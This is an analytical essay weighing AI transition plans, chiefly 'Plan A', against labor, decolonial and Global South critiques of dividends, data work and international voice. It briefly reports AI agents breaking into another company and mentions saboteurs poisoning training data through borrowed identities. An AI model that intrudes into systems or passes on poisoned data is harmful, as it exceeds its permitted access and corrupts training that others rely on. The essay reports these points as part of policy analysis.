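Suppose the strikers want a slower sorting line, which would cost the company $50,000 a day. When people do 90 percent of the work, the company loses about seven times as much by refusing as by agreeing. When they do 5 percent, it loses less by refusing and could let the strike go on forever. The workers it has already laid off can't cost it any money by striking.

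The few workers who remain could still bargain over their own pay. A 10 percent raise for them would cost the company $3,000 a day, and a strike would cost it $20,000 a day, the same ratio as for the larger workforce. But they would lose the power to win changes that affect the whole company, or to strike on behalf of the people who have gone.

The last column is an exception. A small group can have great power if everything else depends on it, as dockworkers and air traffic controllers have shown, but only while the employer can't replace its members. Plan A's AI systems match the best human experts, so most workers who were still irreplaceable would be protected by a law, such as one requiring a human pharmacist to approve each prescription.

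Plan A's cap on robots would also protect some workers, though the countries in the deal adopt it largely to prevent an arms race. An employer that wanted to replace a striking packer with a robot would need a permit, which would cost about $200,000 and might not be available. Packers would gain some bargaining power from the shortage, but the cap rises quickly, and they would lose that power as it rose.

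If workers' bargaining power is going to shrink, they should use it while they have it. In the forum discussion *Job less utopia macroeconomics in the age of AGI*, one commenter sees no solution except a worldwide popular movement built "while the masses of people still have some power". The New Republic's *Who Should Own the Robots?* argues that displacing workers will make organising both harder and more necessary. A union could therefore welcome the dividend but insist on settling its terms in the 2020s, when a strike would still give it leverage.

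### Could votes replace the strike?

Pensioners can't strike either, yet tens of millions of Americans rely on Social Security and few politicians dare to cut it. In Plan A, over 90 percent of the population would have an even greater stake in the dividend, making them a far larger voting bloc than pensioners have ever been. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Mowshowitz adds that governments can create payments very quickly. The American government handed out trillions of dollars during the pandemic, which few people would have predicted in January 2020.

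The comparison with pensioners is encouraging but imperfect. Pensioners paid into the system for decades, so most people think they have earned their checks, and younger workers support a scheme they expect to collect from later. Recipients of an AI dividend could base their claim only on citizenship. The pandemic payments, which people also received without paying in, ended once the emergency passed.

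Alaska, a closer parallel, has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half of that year's payment because the state was short of money, and the state's supreme court upheld the veto. Alaskans have kept the dividend but have not managed to restore the old formula. Voters seem better able to protect a payment's existence than its size. Losing half of a $1 million yearly dividend would be bearable, but losing half of a $45,000 one would leave many people unable to pay their rent.

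Epoch AI's *Controlling the capital after AGI* argues that people who produce nothing could, in principle, go on receiving transfers indefinitely. Today, taxpayers fund the courts that punish rich people who cheat on their taxes, partly because the courts would punish them too if they didn't pay. The owners of robots could enforce taxes on each other in the same way.

But the essay also explains why people might want a stronger guarantee. In theory, robot owners could support everyone else without any government policy if each owner cooperated only with owners who made a yearly gift to the rest of the population. That arrangement could be stable, but few people would want their children's income to depend on it. The recipients would have no part in enforcing it and would have to hope that the owners kept refusing to cooperate with anyone who stopped giving.

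Recipients can help enforce the dividend by voting, if the government still answers to voters. Plan A leaves day-to-day policy with human governments and gives aligned AI systems the final say over nuclear weapons, partly so that nobody can use them in a coup. That would help protect elections. However, a government funded by permit fees no longer needs to tax its citizens' wages, so it may listen to its citizens less. Some governments with oil money have become less responsive in this way, although Norway's hasn't.

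### Ownership and the off switch

Citizens might be safer if they owned part of the AI companies, especially if their shares gave them power over the companies' decisions. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed something like this in June 2026. Under his bill, the public would own half of every AI company with more than $200 million in annual sales (Fortune, 2026). Sanders estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and that a 5 percent yearly dividend would pay each American about $1,000.

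That sum is tiny compared with Plan A's, but it comes with more control. The president would nominate, and the Senate would confirm, a seven-member commission to represent the public's interest in the companies. According to Android Authority, the commission could block decisions that would hurt the public. The 5 percent stake that OpenAI reportedly offered the Trump administration would be much less likely to give the government that power.

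Public ownership still wouldn't give workers a say in their own workplaces. The commission's members would owe their jobs to the president and the Senate, and they might approve a warehouse system that packers hated if it increased everyone's dividend. Unions know this problem from public employers. Teachers and postal workers need contracts even though the public owns the schools and the post office.

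A power to switch machines off would be closer to a strike. At the parcel company, suspending the permits for the machines that do 95 percent of the work could cost it $950,000 in sales a day without saving it any wages. Plan A already contains much of what this power would need, since companies can't run large numbers of robots without permits or large data centers without inspectors, but it leaves the controls with governments. Lawmakers could let an elected body of dividend recipients suspend some permits if the government failed to pay the dividend.

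A small group that could shut down half the economy could also extort money from everyone else. The group might become another target for AI systems or foreign governments to manipulate, which would be a concern under Plan A. Unions have long faced the first problem. In many countries, essential workers have to give notice before they strike or keep a minimum service running, and similar rules could apply here.

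The political scientist Alexander Hertel-Fernandez makes a more modest proposal in *Solidarity Insurance for AI* (2026), which was not written with Plan A in mind. Unions would run a new system of unemployment benefits and retraining, which would put people who lost their jobs in contact with a union when they would otherwise drop out of the labor movement. Unions have long managed unemployment insurance in Sweden, Denmark and Finland, where membership is much higher than in America.

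Plan A could borrow this by having the government still pay the dividend to everyone equally, while unions or similar associations handled claims and complaints and represented recipients in negotiations over its size. Recipients would then have an organisation before they needed one, whereas a payment sent straight to 270 million separate bank accounts gives people no reason to meet.

### Is mass job loss avoidable?

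Gene Sperling, who advised Presidents Clinton and Obama on the economy, argues in *On AI* (2026) that if AI threatens to cause major job loss, policy should aim for full employment. In Sperling's view, Silicon Valley promoted universal basic income as a way to accept and cope with permanently higher joblessness, and the newer proposals for an AI dividend repeat the mistake. The essay is about such proposals in general, but the objection applies to Plan A, where almost everyone stops working and the government sends them money.

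The think tank Brookings (2026) divides possible policies into four groups, including "brakes" that slow automation, "steers" that influence how employers and workers use AI, and "buffers" such as unemployment benefits. The dividend is a very large buffer. Unions mostly ask for brakes and steers, because these could save a job before anyone needs a benefit.

Rodriguez and Cox quote Kokotajlo as saying that the world would be much better off if AI companies automated miscellaneous other jobs first and their own last. The safety concern is that a company that automates its own research can build up a dangerous lead before the public has seen what its systems can do. But call center jobs are among those miscellaneous jobs, so a union representing call center workers sees layoffs in the spread of AI through the economy, which the planners see as a protection against concentrated power.

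Most current forecasts are much milder than Plan A. Windfall Trust reports that Goldman Sachs expects AI to temporarily displace just over 9 percent of American workers over ten years. Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026), at the AI company Anthropic's research institute, model three paths to 2030. In the mildest, AI raises unemployment by a tenth of a percentage point. In the most extreme, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work and the economy grows 15 percent a year, well below the growth Plan A projects for two years later.

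Companies that use AI heavily aren't yet shrinking, either. One study in the newsletter found that they had increased their headcount, including early-career workers, by 10 to 12 percent compared with similar firms that adopted AI more slowly. Two Harvard researchers replied that growing companies may spend more on everything, including AI. They are right that the study can't show that AI creates jobs, but it does make it harder to argue that mass layoffs have already begun.

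If AI became able to do nearly every job more cheaply than people, governments could still protect some jobs by law. New Jersey has banned drivers from pumping their own gas since 1949, which keeps attendants in work. A country could reserve teaching, nursing or court judgments for people and accept the higher cost, and many patients might prefer a human nurse anyway. Protecting every job this way would be much harder, because companies would move production to places without such rules. A job that exists only by law also may not offer the dignity that Sperling has in mind.

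A rich government could also pay people to work. Anthropic's economic proposals, as the newsletter summarises them, include public investment in human-facing jobs if unemployment passes its historical peaks. Anthropic would also support slowing AI development if workers lost jobs faster than the economy could adjust, provided the same limits applied to every company. Plan A's permits could fund a large jobs program. The $12 trillion it spends on dividends in the first year could instead pay 100 million people $120,000 each to teach, care for others or restore rivers. People, including those in unions, disagree about whether that would be better than giving everyone $45,000 and letting them choose, which is a premise dispute about the value of work.

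Plan A and the unions are closer on slowing automation than either side may realise. Plan A already limits automation by capping the number of robots, and the size of that cap is a political choice. Letting the number of robots double each year instead of quadrupling would keep more people in manual jobs for longer. It might not shrink the dividend much, since each permit would cost more. *Plan A by AI 2040* expects American politicians to fight over the cap, with Democrats demanding a strict one to protect jobs and Republicans a loose one to create wealth. It also warns that the cap may come too late to soften the effect on workers, since Plan A introduces it in 2032 and the review's median forecast for a large labor shock without regulation is 2031.

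## What do scholars mean when they call AI development colonial, and does it apply to the plans?

Plan A pays its dividend to American adults, but the AI that funds it depends on people in many other countries. Some label training data in Nairobi or Dhaka, and others mine metals in the Congo. Scholars who call AI development colonial think these people get so little out of it because empires once forced many of the same countries to supply cheap labor and raw materials.

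Scholars call AI development "colonial" in two senses, which need different evidence. Some mean that AI companies profit from inequalities that colonialism left behind. Others make the bolder claim that taking data is itself a new colonialism, which affects nearly everyone, including people in London and New York.

### What survives colonialism

The Peruvian sociologist Aníbal Quijano used the phrase "coloniality of power" for the colonial hierarchies that remained after the empires ended. *Decolonial AI* (Mohamed, Png and Isaac, 2020) lists four things that coloniality controls in Quijano's account: authority, the economy, gender and sexuality, and knowledge. For example, a country can have its own flag and parliament while its universities teach in the coloniser's language and foreigners own its mines.

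Mohamed and colleagues look for the same patterns in AI. They describe automated decisions that deepen an existing hierarchy, companies that take advantage of people who are already badly off, and international rules that concentrate power in a few hands. One of their examples is Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy that tested its tools in elections in Nigeria in 2015 and Kenya in 2017, partly because data protection was weaker there than in Britain. They write that it meant to use the tools later in American and British elections. That may be true of the Nigerian work, but the Kenyan election came too late to be a test for Donald Trump's first victory, nine months earlier, or the Brexit referendum, over a year earlier.

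Mohamed and colleagues acknowledge that the theory has limits. Dividing the world into centers of power and peripheries can reduce it to "the West and the rest", and scholars who do this can end up speaking for people they have never consulted.

*Decolonial AI* came out years before any of the four texts, but it criticises an earlier document from people worried about advanced AI, the Asilomar principles, a list of guidelines from a 2017 conference in California. According to Mohamed and colleagues, the list concentrated on autonomous weapons and the safety of human-level AI. They object that it did not mention that people in the conflict zones of developing countries feel such risks first, or address whose values it represented. This is partly unfair, because the principles also call for the prosperity AI creates to benefit all of humanity, though they don't specify who would decide how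 to share it.

Quijano's point about knowledge also applies to the definition of superintelligence, because somebody has to choose which tasks and experts count. Many African communities count responsibility toward others as part of intelligence, and the tests that AI companies publicize hardly measure it. This is a fair objection to the word "superintelligence", but it is a weak objection to the plans, because a system could be unintelligent by the standards of a Zambian village and still be able to break into a bank.

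### Is taking data like taking land?

Nick Couldry of the London School of Economics and Ulises Mejias of the State University of New York make the bolder claim, which they introduced in the article *Data colonialism* (2018). In *Making data colonialism liveable* (2019), they accept that the methods, scale and setting of dispossession have changed, but argue that the drive to acquire "territory" and resources that yield economic value has not. By 2022, in *The Decolonial Turn in Data and Technology Research*, they were putting data extraction on a par with the landgrab that began historical colonialism. They told the LSE Review of Books that elites are once again trying to seize the world's resources, and that a new social order is forming around the attempt.

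In *Data Grab* (2024), Ulises Mejias and Nick Couldry describe four stages that the old and new colonialism share: exploration, expansion, exploitation and extermination. Arun (2025), a legal scholar at Yale, explains in the review *‘Data Colonialism’ and the Political Economy of Big Tech* that they mean a new colonialism running alongside what remains of the old one, rather than a metaphor or a literal comparison. Settlers often treated inhabited land as if it belonged to nobody, and companies now treat data about people's daily lives in much the same way.

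An obvious objection to the colonial comparison is that data can be copied. People whose photos end up in a training set still have the photos, while a farmer who loses a field can no longer plant it. Economists call such goods non-rival because one person's use leaves no less for others. Pistor (2020) argues in *Preventing Data Authoritarianism* that raw data, unlike gold or oil, are so abundant that they have no intrinsic economic value.

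Mejias answered the objection in *AI and the tyranny of the data commons*, published by Al Jazeera in 2023. He wrote that data may look non-rival, but the resources and human effort behind them, including the work of labeling millions of pictures, are not. He also pointed to a double standard in which anyone who treats a company's data as common property is considered a thief, while companies may take whatever the public has put online.

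The part about effort doesn't work very well. A labeler's hours are scarce, but somebody hired the labeler for those hours, so the complaint is about wages, not about taking data. Copying a photo also doesn't use up more of the photographer's effort. The double standard is a better argument. *Please skip Hardin, just focus on Ostrom* (2023), a blog post that found Mejias's answer garbled, suggested he should have focused on how companies keep others away from the data they hold. *Data Is Non Rivalrous. Why Have We Enclosed It?* (2026) develops a similar idea by comparing companies' terms of service to Britain's Inclosure Act of 1773, which let landowners end villagers' rights to use common land.

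Suppose a company records the speakers of a small language and then sells them a translation service. The speakers still have their language, but they can't inspect or copy the model built from their speech, and the professional translators among them lose customers. The company has gained something like a landlord's power over them. *Confronting Data Inequality* (Fisher and Streinz 2021) also treats unequal control over data as the central problem, and Pistor warns that data concentrated in a few hands are a means of control. On this account, the charge of data colonialism holds even though copying data doesn't take it away from anyone, but the practice is closer to enclosing land than to taking gold.

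Arun also doubts the comparison with raw materials, because data are never raw. Somebody has to decide what to record and how to classify people. For Arun, the violence of these decisions is less like stealing a community's oil and more like rebuilding a seafaring town without piers.

Whether all this counts as colonialism depends on what colonialism requires. Nguyen (2024), in *From Bloody Hell to Landless Empire*, starts from the British East India Company, which had about 260,000 soldiers in 1800, more than twice as many as the British Army. A company can therefore be a colonial power. Nguyen suggests that economic exploitation may be essential to colonialism, but land and physical violence may not be. People can hardly take part in politics or pay their taxes without the internet, so their consent to data collection means little more than that of someone handing a wallet to a mugger.

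Irene Fubara-Manuel, a contributor to a chapter on data colonialism in *Dialogues in Data Power* (2024), thinks that goes too far. Fubara-Manuel regards violence and dehumanisation as the root of colonisation, and thinks a loose metaphor hides them. William Herschel, a British official in Bengal, took the handprint of a local contractor, Rajyadhar Kōnāi, in place of a signature. Herschel later sent it to Francis Galton, who established the science of fingerprinting. Britain now demands more data from travellers from its former colonies, whose parents could often enter on British colonial passports. This is a far more convincing case of continuity than an Instagram account, because the same state is using a later form of the same technique on people from the same places.

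China is another difficulty for the theory. *Decolonising “Data Colonialism”* argues that Couldry and Mejias treat colonialism as having a fixed essence, and that this approach works especially badly for China. Foreign empires once seized parts of the country, and its companies now collect data on a scale that only American ones can match.

### What data workers earn and sign

In the same chapter of *Dialogues in Data Power*, the sociologist Clément Le Ludec asks how anyone can put an Instagram user who posts pictures on the same level as someone in Madagascar who processes data for 40 hours a week to survive. Le Ludec's team interviewed 147 workers, managers and directors at ten Malagasy companies and surveyed 296 data workers. The workers usually earned between 96 and 126 euros a month, or about 55 to 73 cents an hour for a 40-hour week. Their team leaders earned eight to ten times as much.

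Those wages come from research published in 2023 and are now dated. The figure of less than two dollars an hour for Kenyan workers is dated too, though T20 Brasil, a policy forum linked to the G20, was still repeating it in the present tense after *Time* had reported it. Ownership probably changes more slowly than pay. Madagascar created tax-free zones for textile factories in 1989, and digital companies later moved in. Of the 48 digital companies Le Ludec counts there, French entrepreneurs own 26 and Malagasy citizens own nine. Most of the workers have been to university and speak fluent French, which some learned at the Institut Français, a cultural center run by the French state. This is coloniality in Quijano's sense, and recognizing it doesn't require thinking of data as land. Le Ludec prefers the terms "digital coloniality" and "data extractivism" to "data colonialism".

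*'Ghostcrafting AI'* (Rahman and Sultana, 2025) describes more recent conditions in South Asia. It draws on eight months of fieldwork between May 2024 and August 2025 with people in Bangladesh who find work through online platforms such as Upwork and Fiverr. The researchers interviewed 34 people and sat in on almost 60 hours of training classes. Participants reported low wages, unreliable payment, and ranking systems that made them less visible to clients after a pause in their work or a drop in their ratings. Clients and platforms made them sign confidentiality agreements, stopped them from showing finished work in their portfolios, and sometimes threatened to sue those who claimed credit for it.

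The workers found ways around these rules. Some posed as Americans, using borrowed identity documents and software that disguised their location. Others hid their phone numbers inside images so that clients could pay them without the platform taking its fee. Many were also proud of the work, which carries prestige in poor communities as a technology job. This pride explains why someone might object to the terms and still fear losing the job, but it doesn't show that the terms are fair.

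Rahman and Sultana recruited many of their participants through training centers and charities, and only 15 of the 34 did data annotation. Web development and graphic design were nearly as common. Their study is good evidence of how contracts and ratings affect people, but not of what the average data worker earns.

Kenya's data workers have organised more visibly. *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, 2026) reported in March that Kenyans still did the underpaid work behind AI training, content moderation and sex chatbots, and that the Data Labelers Association was fighting back. A year earlier, *In Kenya's slums, they're doing our digital dirty work* (Cockerell, 2025) found that the industry relied on underpaid workers from Nairobi's poorest districts.

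Much of the Kenyan dispute is about psychological harm. Moderators in Nairobi who reviewed violent posts for Facebook and Instagram say the work damaged their mental health, and Ngugi (2026), in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health*, reported in November that they and the company still disagreed about who is accountable. In Kenya's Standard newspaper, Odongo's *The human cost of keeping social media clean* describes serious psychological harm among people who did this work for the contractor Sama, and Nabiswa's *Outsourcing boom faces scrutiny over cost of digital labour* reports that more than 100 former workers are seeking accountability for conditions they call exploitative. These accounts come from one side of an ongoing dispute, but they are hard to dismiss when so many people describe the same harm. Confidentiality agreements like the Bangladeshi ones make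 it harder for outsiders to check them.

The Data Workers' Inquiry tries to avoid that problem by having data workers study their own workplaces. Its 19 researchers work in Venezuela, Kenya, Syria and Brazil, but also in France and Germany. Bad conditions in two former colonial powers suggest that colonial history isn't the whole explanation, although it could still explain who ends up in those jobs.

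Low pay alone wouldn't prove the colonial argument either. Almost every job pays less in Nairobi than in San Francisco, and Mohamed and colleagues acknowledge that outsourced labeling brings income and flexibility to places that need both. Better evidence would show whether labelers earn less than other Kenyans with the same education, whether they can complain without losing their jobs, and how much of the client's money reaches them. The studies from Madagascar and Bangladesh are most informative about contracts and ownership, and on those points they support the critics. The Cairo Review's *AI's Dark Secrets* (2026) concludes that multinational companies should answer for the wellbeing of data workers wherever they are. People can accept that conclusion without agreeing on whether AI development is colonial.

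### Who lives with the mines and the data centers?

Benedetta Brevini, another contributor to *Dialogues in Data Power*, argues that work on data colonialism also gives too little weight to the environment. She cites a forecast that the European Union's demand for lithium will rise by 3,500 percent by 2050 and attributes the growing demand for minerals to AI. This blames AI far too much, because lithium goes mostly into batteries, above all for electric cars, and an AI chip contains next to none. Arun rightly includes the children who risk their lives mining cobalt in the Congo among the people the data economy depends on, but their cobalt also goes mainly into batteries for phones and cars.

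Brevini's account of where the mines are is better supported. Many mining projects in the global South are on indigenous territories, and a new mine can force communities off their land without adequate compensation or consent. The comparison with historical colonialism applies almost directly here, because the companies are taking actual land.

The colonial description fits data centers less well than mines, because colonial history explains much less about where data centers are located. In *Digital capitalism is a mine not a cloud*, Jung describes Berlin's largest data center, which gets its electricity from a nearby coal-fired power station. The people who breathe that smoke live in a former imperial capital. The United States has more data centers than any other country, and its residents also put up with much of their noise and their demand for water and power.

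### From exploitation to exclusion

The extraction argument assumes that AI companies will go on needing people in poor countries. In *The Invisibility Hypothesis* (March 2026), Lechuga López and Lara consider what happens if they don't. They write that colonialism was brutal but depended on people. An economy run by artificial general intelligence (AGI) might not, which could move much of the global South "from exploitation to exclusion".

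They expect exclusion to begin before machines can do everyone's job. As AI systems take over decisions about credit, insurance and supply contracts, they will favor people whose identity and transactions they can verify. A woman who sells vegetables for cash in a street market may run a sound business, but a lending system finds no payslips or tax returns and turns her down. She loses her chance to expand even though nobody has automated her work. Without the loan she also can't buy from a wholesaler who issues receipts, so a year later she has even fewer records to show.

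Lechuga López and Lara describe three possible futures. In the best one, expert medical advice and schooling become cheap everywhere, and birthplace stops mattering. In the worst, the rich economies no longer need the global South's labor or markets, and extract its minerals with few local workers. They consider a middle path most plausible, in which informal economies continue but become disconnected from AI-run finance and government, and inequality deepens without a clear break. Wealthy people in Lagos or São Paulo would stay connected, so the divide would be between classes as well as between countries.

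The paper responds to AI companies' promises about AGI, not to the transition plans, and it offers a hypothesis more than a finding. Its one figure maps national income, corruption and population, which shows that the world is unequal but not that AI lenders reject market traders. Kenya is a counterexample, because lenders there have used mobile payment records since 2012 to offer small loans to people with no credit history. AI could make such lending cheaper still by reading photographs of traders' handwritten accounts. But many of these loans are expensive, so becoming visible to lenders can also expose people to exploitation.

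Extraction and exclusion can't both describe the same worker at once. If AI will always depend on hidden human labor, data workers have bargaining power, and the Data Labelers Association could one day delay a new model by refusing to work. If AI makes them unnecessary, then like the parcel company's laid-off workers, they can strike without costing their employer anything. The exclusion argument also assumes that AI will become very capable, which Bender and Hanna reject. The argument is much closer to Plan A, in which machines do nearly all the work by 2037.

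However, extraction and exclusion could happen one after the other, or to different people. A mining company might automate its pits and lay off the miners but keep shipping out the ore. It would then be extracting from the country and excluding its people.

Employment figures for data work would be the best evidence for either the extraction or the exclusion argument. Suppose an AI company pays 1,000 people in Nairobi to rate chatbot answers. If the extraction argument is right, the company will hire more of them as it grows and keep their pay low. If the exclusion argument is right, it will close the office and use one model to rate another's answers. A third possibility is that it will pay for recordings of lawyers and engineers at work instead, as OpenBrain does in *AI 2027*, and the money will move to people in richer countries. Koebler's reporting and the Bangladeshi fieldwork show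 that the poorly paid jobs still existed in 2025 and 2026, so the extraction argument describes the present better. Neither can show whether there are fewer such jobs than before, and exclusion can't be ruled out when AI improves as fast as it did this year.

### Arundhati Roy on whose warnings count

The Indian novelist Arundhati Roy (2026) makes this critique in a literary essay, *Apocalypse Now and Then*, published in October. Roy fears a world in which "a million languages and cultures are pureed into glop". She also mocks the AI executives who announce that their machines may end civilisation and then promise to do their best, "having established their suzerainty over our species". Suzerainty is an empire's authority over a subject state.

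The satire contains an argument about which warnings the executives choose to hear. They rushed to respond when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over the risk of extinction, but they did not rally to Meredith Whittaker, who left Google in 2019 after objecting to its work on military drones, or to Timnit Gebru a year later. Roy thinks that talk of extinction makes the companies look powerful just before they sell shares to the public, whereas Whittaker and Gebru made specific charges against specific products. This argument improves on the usual complaint about criti-hype by comparing cases, but the cases are years apart. By September 2026, OpenAI's agents had broken into another company, so executives had more reason to answer a warning about losing control than in 2019.

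Roy also writes about the American strike on a girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran, which killed 156 people, 120 of them schoolchildren, and remarks that "machine-planned murders come guilt-free". Newsweek reported in November that American officials blamed the strike on outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. People made those mistakes, which makes it more troubling that nobody has been held accountable.

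The essay is about the men who run AI companies and does not discuss any of the four texts. Its charge of suzerainty would need to change to apply to Plan A, which moves the most important decisions from the companies to two governments. Most of the world would still have to live with decisions made by others, though how much say the plans give other countries is a separate question.

### What chip tracking leaves out

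Plan A and the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would both track AI chips from the factory to the data center. Either would create a detailed record of where each chip is and what it is doing, but not of who mined the metals in the data center or who labeled the data that the chips process.

A treaty about catastrophe can leave working conditions to other laws, so omitting these people is not automatically a gap. International nuclear inspectors, for example, track uranium from roughly the point at which it is pure enough to enrich, and they don't monitor miners' health. But people may wait a long time for those other laws. Many of the Navajo men who dug uranium for American bombs died of lung cancer, and Congress didn't pass a separate law to compensate miners until 1990.

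Planners have a stronger duty toward people whom their own plan would harm, and the two plans differ here. Scher and colleagues' halt would probably reduce demand for new chips, so it would hardly make mining worse. But it would end nearly all large training runs, and many of the labeling contracts that go with them. Workers in Nairobi and Dhaka could lose their income within weeks because of a treaty their governments had no part in drafting. The draft contains nothing for them, but a modest compensation fund could fill this small gap. Social media companies would still need content moderators, so those workers would keep their jobs and continue to suffer the psychological harm that comes with them.

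In Plan A the gap is larger, because the plan assumes enormous growth. The American cap for 2032 allows computing power equal to 5 billion H100 chips. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 5 billion would need about 3.5 trillion watts, roughly the average output of all the world's power stations today. Chips will be more efficient by then, but even if they did ten times as much work per watt, they would use about three quarters as much electricity as the whole United States does now. The 80 million robots would matter less at first. A humanoid robot needs a battery of only about 2 kilowatt-hours, so all of them together would need about as much battery material as 3 million electric cars. But if the cap kept quadrupling each year, after two more years it would allow enough robots to match more than 40 million cars. A plan that deliberately allows this much building should include measures for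 the land, water and miners involved, and Alexander's account of Plan A doesn't describe any.

How data workers are treated also affects the danger that the planners care most about. Plan A seals off its strongest systems, but the data that trains them may come from people whom no inspector has met. Some of Rahman and Sultana's participants worked under borrowed identities to earn a living, and a saboteur could also use a borrowed identity to slip harmful examples into a model's training data. Paying data workers properly and letting them work under their own names would make the supply chain both safer and fairer.

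MacAskill and Moorhouse come closest to the critics' concerns, perhaps unintentionally. They fear a land grab for resources in space and want institutions to prepare for it now. A decolonial scholar could reasonably ask why those institutions shouldn't start with the mines of the Congo, where people already live with the results of an earlier land grab.

It would not be technically hard to add rules about how people are treated to a chip registry. Since 2010, American law has required listed companies to investigate whether the tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold in their products come from the Congo or its neighbors, and Nvidia already files reports under this law. A data center license could similarly require the operator to name its labeling contractors and let their workers speak to inspectors. Political agreement would be harder, since China might refuse any treaty that let foreigners ask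 about labor conditions, and a planner could decide that a deal on chips matters more than a clause on wages. The American law also had an unintended effect, because some companies found it simplest to stop buying Congolese metal, and many small-scale miners lost their income.

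## What voice and share do the plans give the rest of the world?

About four in five people live outside the United States and China. A plan can give them a voice in decisions, a share of the benefits, or both. Villagers who receive free electricity from a dam they were never consulted about, for example, have a share but no voice.

Critics say that most of the world is getting neither a voice in AI nor a fair share of its benefits. CADE's *Global South groups call for greater equity in international AI governance* reports a statement by two coalitions, which argue that the communities supplying AI's labor, minerals and energy have little influence over it and don't benefit in proportion to what they contribute. The coalitions were writing about AI governance in general. No postcolonial scholar seems to have published an analysis of what Plan A, or the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues,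 offers other countries, so the critics haven't applied these complaints to the two plans themselves.

### Why African researchers want a say in AI safety

*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025), published before either plan, makes the most detailed case for giving the rest of the world a voice. The 25 researchers and practitioners who wrote it argue that research on frontier AI's risks is still at an early stage, so whoever takes part now will influence what everyone later measures and regulates. They fear that powerful governments' focus on technical questions will draw attention away from social and economic effects, which hit poorer countries harder.

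Some of the examples Segun and colleagues give concern language. Deepfakes and AI-generated hate speech worsened ethnic conflict in Ethiopia during the Tigray war, and a laboratory that tests its models only in English would be unlikely to notice incitement in Tigrinya. The researchers want an early warning system with tests in more than 25 African languages, an African AI safety institute, and a yearly forum at the African Union level. When they wrote, no African country had a dedicated institute, although Kenya belonged to the international network. Only 26.8 percent of the states measured had taken concrete steps on AI safety, accuracy or reliability. African governments are responsible for fixing some of this, since no foreign power stops them from testing the software they buy.

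Marie-Therese Png, who co-wrote *Decolonial AI*, wants people in the global South to contribute more than expertise. In a 2022 paper on AI governance, Png gives them three roles: challenging institutions that exclude them, interpreting risks with local and historical knowledge, and offering other ways to govern. An institute that tests models in Amharic would fill the second role, but it could still have no way to challenge decisions.

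Giving a government a voice doesn't always give its people one. Ugandan police said that facial recognition cameras had helped them track down and arrest more than 836 suspects, and activists worry about how else the police will use the cameras. If Uganda had a vote in a global AI body, the government that bought the cameras would cast it. Segun and colleagues at least recognise this problem in their action plan, which puts the human rights of the most vulnerable people first.

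Segun and colleagues write that the risks of AI catastrophe may be more severe in Africa because of its existing vulnerabilities and limited resources. They cite *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, a December 2024 paper by Cecil Abungu and four co-authors, against the view that poor countries have more urgent problems. COVID-19 is a fair precedent, since roughly one in ten Africans was fully vaccinated at the end of 2021, when most people in rich countries were. If someone used AI to design a worse virus, it would probably spread in Lagos long before a vaccine was available there.

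Planners might use the same argument to say that who negotiates the transition matters less if a safer one protects everyone, but people who all want safety may still disagree about speed. Malaria kills about 600,000 people a year, most of them young African children, and Plan A expects its AI systems to cure various diseases. A Nigerian health minister might therefore want to move faster than an American president would, or might want to move more slowly because Nigeria would cope worse if something went wrong, and nobody will know which without asking. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that even Plan A means "playing Russian roulette with everyone", though he thinks every alternative is worse. Most of the people exposed to that risk would have no say in the pace of the transition.

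### What standing do other countries have in Plan A?

The AI Futures Project's Plan A aims to spread power across more companies and countries, according to Axios. The project does not want two superpowers to keep AI for themselves. Kokotajlo considers a monopoly on AI terrible, and expects others to catch up because of the rule that companies must publish their research. In the plan, companies in several countries have reached the level at which everyone pauses by the mid-2030s. The deal creates no global regulator. Each country regulates its own companies, and the others can check what they are doing.

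It is much less clear how countries would make decisions together. Alexander writes in *Introducing Plan A* that the United States and China will "at some point" bring in other countries as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers". They would follow the rules in exchange for data centers on their territory, access to the AI systems and a share of future wealth. Alexander adds that this isn't strictly necessary, because no other country can do much with AI, "but it's a nice gesture". That is one contributor's opinion, which the AI Futures Project hasn't officially endorsed. Rodriguez and Cox report a firmer rule, under which the deal would eventually include every country with a major AI program or a part of the chip supply chain. Taiwan and the Netherlands would qualify easily. Senegal might not, and the Congo's case would depend on whether mining tantalum for electronics counts as part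 of the chip supply chain.

In its plan, the AI Futures Project writes that countries will end up banning any training practice that "a majority of nations (weighted by bargaining clout)" generally considers unsafe. In its example, set in 2031, a Chinese company finds a promising way for AI systems to learn on the job. Companies and nonprofits around the world argue about it in public. American regulators want a ban but Chinese regulators don't, so the US president phones Xi Jinping. The two men bargain, threaten and yell at each other until Xi agrees to a ban if America adopts one too. A Brazilian scientist could influence the public argument, but Brazil's government takes no part in the presidents' negotiation.

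The weight of other countries' votes would depend on how clout is measured. Suppose votes were weighted by computing power, with 60 percent for the United States, 25 percent for China and 15 percent for everyone else. The other 190 or so countries could vote unanimously and still lose to either superpower alone. The International Monetary Fund also weights votes, and the United States holds enough of them to block its biggest decisions. But the IMF publishes its weights, and in 2024 African countries won another seat on its board after years of pressure. They would find it harder to campaign against an unwritten formula.

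*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a post on the alignment community's main forum, makes a similar complaint for a different reason. It argues that an agreement is supposed to replace raw bargaining with procedures, as the World Trade Organization's dispute system is meant to do. Without such procedures, Washington and Beijing may refuse to sign, and neither is likely to give third countries the deciding vote. One of Plan A's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and would gladly accept a better design. The author thought research transparency and a threat to destroy each other's compute would still be a significant improvement on today's situation, even if countries had to improvise the rest. That may be true, but countries other than the US and China can't tell from the plan when anyone has to listen to them.

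Kokotajlo compares the deal to the Second World War, when American and Soviet officials coordinated constantly despite distrusting each other. The comparison shows that rivals can work together, but it should worry smaller countries, because at Yalta in February 1945 the two powers and Britain agreed on Poland's eastern border with no Polish government present.

### Data centers in Mongolia and Canada

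Some countries would have a much larger role than observer, though perhaps not one they would choose. *Executive summary*, by the blogger hardlyworking1, quotes the passage in which America and China decide where to put their new data centers. To ensure that both sides would lose this compute if the deal collapsed, they pick the third countries "least secure against their rival's military intervention". America builds in Mongolia, next to China, and China builds in Canada. If the deal ended, America and Canada would move to seize the Chinese centers, and China would destroy its own chips before those forces arrived. The reverse would happen in Mongolia.

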